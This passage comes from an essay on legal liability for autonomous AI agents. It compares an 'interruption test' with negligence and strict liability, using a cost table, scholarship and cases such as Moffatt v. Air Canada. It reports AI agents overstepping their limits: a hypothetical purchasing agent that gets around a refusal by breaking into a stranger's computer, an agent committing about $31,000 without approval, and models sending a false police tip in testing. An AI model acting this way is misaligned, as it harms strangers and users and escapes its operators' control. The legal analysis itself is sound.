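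A provider that supplies an AI agent to hundreds of firms, and could keep the power to suspend each copy, is in a similar position. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a warning that under traditional agency law, which covers people who act for others, operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". This is a prediction about incentives, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI companies behave this way.

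### The same stop under four rules

Suppose an agent could do $1,000,000 of harm to strangers in a year. The probability of that harm is 4% if the operator has no way to stop the agent and 1% if it has an effective stop, which costs $5,000 a year. The average annual harm is therefore $40,000 without a stop and $10,000 with one. Adding the price of the stop brings the second figure to $15,000, so the stop is still worth having.

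The operator could also buy a token stop for $500, such as an untested button connected to an alarm that nobody watches. This lowers the probability only to 3.9%. The table gives the operator's average yearly cost, including damages, under each rule.

| Rule | No stop | Token stop | Effective stop | Operator's cheapest choice | Average loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption test | $0 | $39,500 | $15,000 | No stop | $40,000 |
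| Strict liability | $40,000 | $39,500 | $15,000 | Effective stop | $0 |
| Negligence, if care requires an effective stop | $40,000 | $39,500 | $5,000 | Effective stop | $10,000 |
| Immunity for anyone with a stop, strict liability for everyone else | $40,000 | $500 | $5,000 | Token stop | $39,000 |

The row for the interruption test assumes that an operator with any kind of stop "could have interrupted" the agent. A court might instead ask whether anyone could have used the stop in time. The operator would then pay for fewer accidents, but it would still have spent $5,000 on an effective stop. Having no stop would cost it nothing, so that is the cheapest option under either reading.

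Under negligence, a court has to decide whether a careful operator would have had a stop. A well-known American formula comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose and sank with nobody on board. Under this formula, a party is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm the precaution could be expected to prevent. Here, the stop costs $5,000 and prevents an average of $30,000 in harm, so an operator who goes without it is careless.

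The claimant must also show that a stop would have prevented the accident. An effective stop would prevent three out of four accidents, so without better evidence a claimant could argue that it would probably have prevented this one. If the records showed exactly which accidents a stop would have prevented, the operator would pay only for those, an average of $30,000 a year, and would still save money by installing the stop.

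In this example, strict liability and negligence lead the operator to choose the same stop. The operator pays for the remaining $10,000 of average harm under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence. In the case of Firm A and Firm B, negligence would leave the stranger unpaid if Firm A's stop was good enough and nobody there was careless.

Giving immunity to anyone with a stop has a worse result than either. The operator saves $4,500 by choosing the token stop over the effective one, while the average harm to strangers rises by $29,000. A legislature could ask for proof that the stop works, such as the timed test Goryachev proposes. If immunity required a tested, effective stop, operators would have the same incentives as under negligence.

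A legal duty to install a stop could also preserve part of the interruption test, but only if the penalty were large enough. An operator that pays nothing without a stop and $15,000 with an effective one will ignore any expected fine below $15,000. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed $150,000. The duty must also specify how well the stop must work. Otherwise, an operator could buy the $500 version and argue after every accident that it could not have acted in time.

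### Firms that cannot pay and stops they want anyway

Suppose the operator has only $100,000. Under strict liability, it would lose an average of $4,000 a year without a stop, because it can't lose more than it has. With an effective stop, it would pay $5,000 plus an average of about $1,000 in damages, so it saves money by doing without one. The stop is worth buying only if the operator's assets exceed about $167,000. Under negligence, the threshold is $125,000, since a stop frees a careful operator from liability altogether. A richer company could exploit this by running its agents through a subsidiary with almost no money.

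Compulsory insurance, which Abdou proposes for the Emirates, would restore the incentive if insurers charged according to risk. Excluding the insurer's own costs, the premium for full cover would be $40,000 a year without a stop and $10,000 with one. *Acting with AI* suggests that insurers could lower premiums for agents that ask for confirmation and keep good records. Insurers would have to check that the stop works, because a token stop and an effective one may look the same on an application form.

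Victims may also be unable to find out whose agent harmed them. If only half of them can identify and sue the operator, then under strict liability the operator pays $20,000 without a stop and $10,000 with one. The stop pays for itself as long as at least one victim in six can sue. Below that share, a register of agents or better records might improve safety more than a stricter standard of liability.

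Suppose false alarms stop the agent needlessly and cost the operator $30,000 a year in lost orders. The stop then costs $35,000 in total and prevents only $30,000 of harm, so it is no longer worth having. The operator would do without it under either rule, but would have to compensate the victims only under strict liability. Under negligence, going without the stop would not be careless, so the victims would bear the whole loss. In practice, the operator should first look for a better stop, perhaps one that pauses purchases above a certain value and lets the rest of the work continue.

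If false alarms mostly hurt other people, the operator may interrupt its agent too often. An ambulance company that is liable for an agent's mistakes but not for delays after a shutdown has a financial reason to shut the agent down whenever anything looks odd. The law should therefore count the harm from stopping an agent as well as the harm from letting it continue.

Some operators will want a way to stop their agents regardless of the law. An agent that can steal from a stranger can also waste its owner's money, and Anthropic's figures on Claude Code suggest that people often interrupt an agent to correct it or because it is stuck. If a stop saved an operator more than $15,000 a year in its own losses, the operator would install one even under the interruption test. Ain similarly argues that customers pay more for a supplier that can control its agents.

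The interruption test would therefore probably not lead every firm to remove its stop, but it would probably change what firms design their stops to prevent. A firm might build a control that freezes its own bank account after $5,000 of unusual spending, but not an alarm for attacks on other companies' computers. The freeze would not have helped the stranger, though the alarm might have.

Liability also affects whether a firm uses an agent at all. Suppose the agent in the example earns its operator $12,000 a year but costs society $15,000, even with an effective stop. If nobody else benefits, the operator should not run it. Under negligence, the operator pays only for the stop and keeps a profit of $7,000. Under strict liability, it would lose $3,000 and so give up the agent. But if the agent also saves the firm's customers $10,000, it is worth running, and strict liability discourages a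 useful activity. This is one of the main points on which legal scholars disagree.

### Negligence or strict liability?

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan writes about the companies that develop general-purpose AI models. He prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of the benefits that risky activities bring to other people. But he thinks present law is inadequate and proposes two changes that would matter a great deal to the stranger.

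The first would let victims recover purely financial losses, which ordinary negligence law often excludes, when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime, the second would let the claimant bring the case before a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A break-in that cancels a customer's order seems to fit both proposals. The stranger could then sue the provider without showing which step in training went wrong, although the jury might still decide that the provider had taken enough care.

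Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also thinks existing law needs adjustment rather than replacement, but he relies on product liability as well as negligence. He argues that AI agents have much in common with traditional products, and that uncertainty about what caused an injury is familiar from medical cases, where a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment. He would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American law imposes strict liability. If poor data had taught the purchasing agent to get around refusals, the stranger might not need to prove carelessness, but the rule against recovering purely financial loss would still be an obstacle.

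Others would go further. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has argued for strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI, and Renee Henson has argued for treating AI as an abnormally dangerous activity when it causes catastrophic harm. *Acting with AI* summarises David Vladeck's argument that advanced AI undermines the usual assumptions about principals and agents so thoroughly that only strict liability may give stable results. Under strict liability, a claimant would not have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done with a system that even its developer does not fully understand.

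Strict liability has another advantage for stops. A court does not need to decide which stop a careful firm would have installed, and the firm has a reason to choose the best one because preventing harm saves it money in damages. Under negligence, a firm may take only the precautions it expects a judge to look for. A judge can easily see whether the agent had a stop button but may find it harder to tell whether the firm should have given the agent fewer passwords. One objection is that strict liability works this well only for firms that can pay damages, and that it may discourage firms from deploying agents whose benefits go mostly to others.

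Ramakrishnan raises a problem that affects both rules. A developer that investigates how its models misbehave creates evidence for future claimants, so fear of lawsuits can discourage it from looking for risks or disclosing them. Firms might avoid knowledge much as they might avoid control. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that officials or independent experts should have the power to make sure developers investigate. Weil is more hopeful about lawsuits, though not about the present law. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct.

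### Control as one factor among several

Some scholars treat control as one factor among several. *Acting with AI* considers it alongside what the user authorised, who relied on whom, what was foreseeable and how far the agent departed from its task. In one of its examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay about $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship. He could not afford that and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend.

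Under the paper's proposal, a court would examine the agent's records and ask whether the harmful step was a means to the user's goal. The sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal, although he had not approved it. He therefore resembles someone who hires an independent contractor and lets them choose their methods, and he would not automatically be responsible for those methods. A developer or deployer that let the agent make financial commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation might be liable instead. If the agent had abandoned his goal for another, the developer would bear all the responsibility under strict product liability.

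The purchasing agent's break-in was also a means to its operator's goal. Under this approach, Firm A would not be automatically responsible if it were only a user who had asked for a component. But it set the agent's permissions, so it may count as a deployer that should have blocked such actions. The result depends more on who could have limited the agent beforehand than on who could have stopped it that night.

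Users could try to reduce their liability under this approach by controlling an agent as little as possible. Under the paper's proposal, however, a user who knowingly grants broad autonomy may bear part of the loss, and courts could count missing or incomplete records against whoever was responsible for keeping them. These rules would make it harder for a firm to benefit from choosing not to monitor an agent, though a court would have to decide how much a customer understood when it clicked on "autonomous mode".

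Under interface's scale, which draws an analogy with self-driving cars, providers bear more of the liability as agents become more autonomous. A firm might therefore choose a more autonomous agent to reduce its own liability. That matters less if the provider has to pay, because it can include the expected damages in its price. In the numerical example, the provider would need to charge an average of $40,000 a year to cover harm by an agent without a stop, but only $15,000 for an agent with one, including the cost of the stop. Customers would have a reason to choose the safer agent. The arrangement fails if the provider goes bankrupt or cannot tell how its customers use the agent.

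Under Kolt's alternative to agency law, responsibility depends on how well each party could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to remedy it afterwards. A court could consider who had seen the safety tests, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had money. This test would count against Firm B because it could have bought the ability to stop the agent or restricted the agent's passwords.

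Kolt's second criterion is more doubtful. It makes payment to the victim more likely, but it could encourage firms to hold few assets, like the subsidiary that runs agents and has no assets of its own. Kolt notes a related risk in agency law's standard of care, which is higher for specialists. If a court held medical agents to a higher standard than general ones, large developers might avoid building them and leave them to smaller companies with less money for safety.

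Kolt does find one part of agency law useful, the American rule that a principal is liable for carelessness in choosing, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Under this rule, Firm B's failure to control its agent would be a reason for liability instead of a defence. *AI Agents are not ready* objects to applying agency law more generally, because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, whereas agency law is designed for one principal and one agent. Agency law also relies on liability to deter the agent, which has no effect on software. The objection is sound, but it does not affect a rule aimed at the carelessness of the people and firms involved.

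### Autonomy as an excuse

A firm whose agent has no stop may argue that the agent acted by itself. California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. Firm B could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in or that a stop would not have prevented it, so the law does not create strict liability.

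*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) gives a broader reason for rejecting the excuse. If an AI system's behaviour has no legal meaning, each person involved can blame the system's autonomy, and nobody is responsible. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat some of this behaviour as intentional for a limited legal purpose, then attribute it to the people and companies behind the system. Courts would not have to decide that the system has a mind or make it a legal person.

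Persistence is one of the factors Gervais and Nay would consider. They ran fifty trials in which an agent met one problem after another, and none of the agents changed its goal, even when it gave up trying. The purchasing agent showed the same persistence when it was refused and looked for another way to get the component. A court that followed Gervais and Nay could more easily treat the break-in as a deliberate act than as a random fault.

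It would still have to choose between the operator and the provider. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each party decided, with developers responsible for training and design and deployers for safeguards and access. Control would therefore affect each party's share, but a firm with little control could still be a defendant. They would also let courts draw conclusions against a defendant that ran a system and cannot explain what the system did. That would give firms a reason to keep good records and might partly offset the incentive to stay ignorant that worries Ramakrishnan.

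### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts have already ruled on AI systems that nobody was monitoring, without considering who could have stopped them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

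Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member understood this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

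The interruption test would have made a simple case harder to decide. No employee could have corrected the chatbot between the question and the answer, but the airline could have switched it off at any time before. The tribunal did not have to decide which moment mattered, because it asked whether Air Canada had been careful about the information it gave customers.

A German court similarly held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI summaries in its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) explains that the court regarded the summaries as an expression of Google's business and rejected the argument that users can check them for themselves. The Canadian tribunal had likewise seen no reason why Moffatt should check one part of Air Canada's website against another.

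These decisions would help the stranger only partly. Both concern what a company tells the public, and Moffatt was a customer who had relied on the answer. The stranger had no dealings with Firm A or Firm B and did not rely on anything they said. Still, the decisions make it difficult for a company to treat an AI system that it uses in its business as a separate party.

### American policy in late 2026

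The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules.

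This position depends on existing law holding the companies liable, which is doubtful. The main federal statute against hacking requires intent, and it is hard to show that anyone intended what an agent did by itself. It is also unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent should pay. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) likewise finds gaps in the law, especially for model developers.

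In addition to relying on lawsuits, the White House told companies in October, through its AI group, the Super Intelligence Force, to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. Such an instruction may help a victim whose case attracts attention, but it does not give anyone a right to damages.

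Two proposals in Congress would change the law. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a bill closer to negligence, which would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has released a draft closer to strict liability, which would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

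As Stanciuc describes them, neither proposal makes liability depend on whether the developer could have interrupted the agent, so a developer would gain nothing by giving up its means of stopping a model. Both target developers, so they would give the stranger a possible claim against the company that developed the purchasing agent's model, but not against Firm A or Firm B for using it. The claim would also depend on whether the final law covered purely financial loss.
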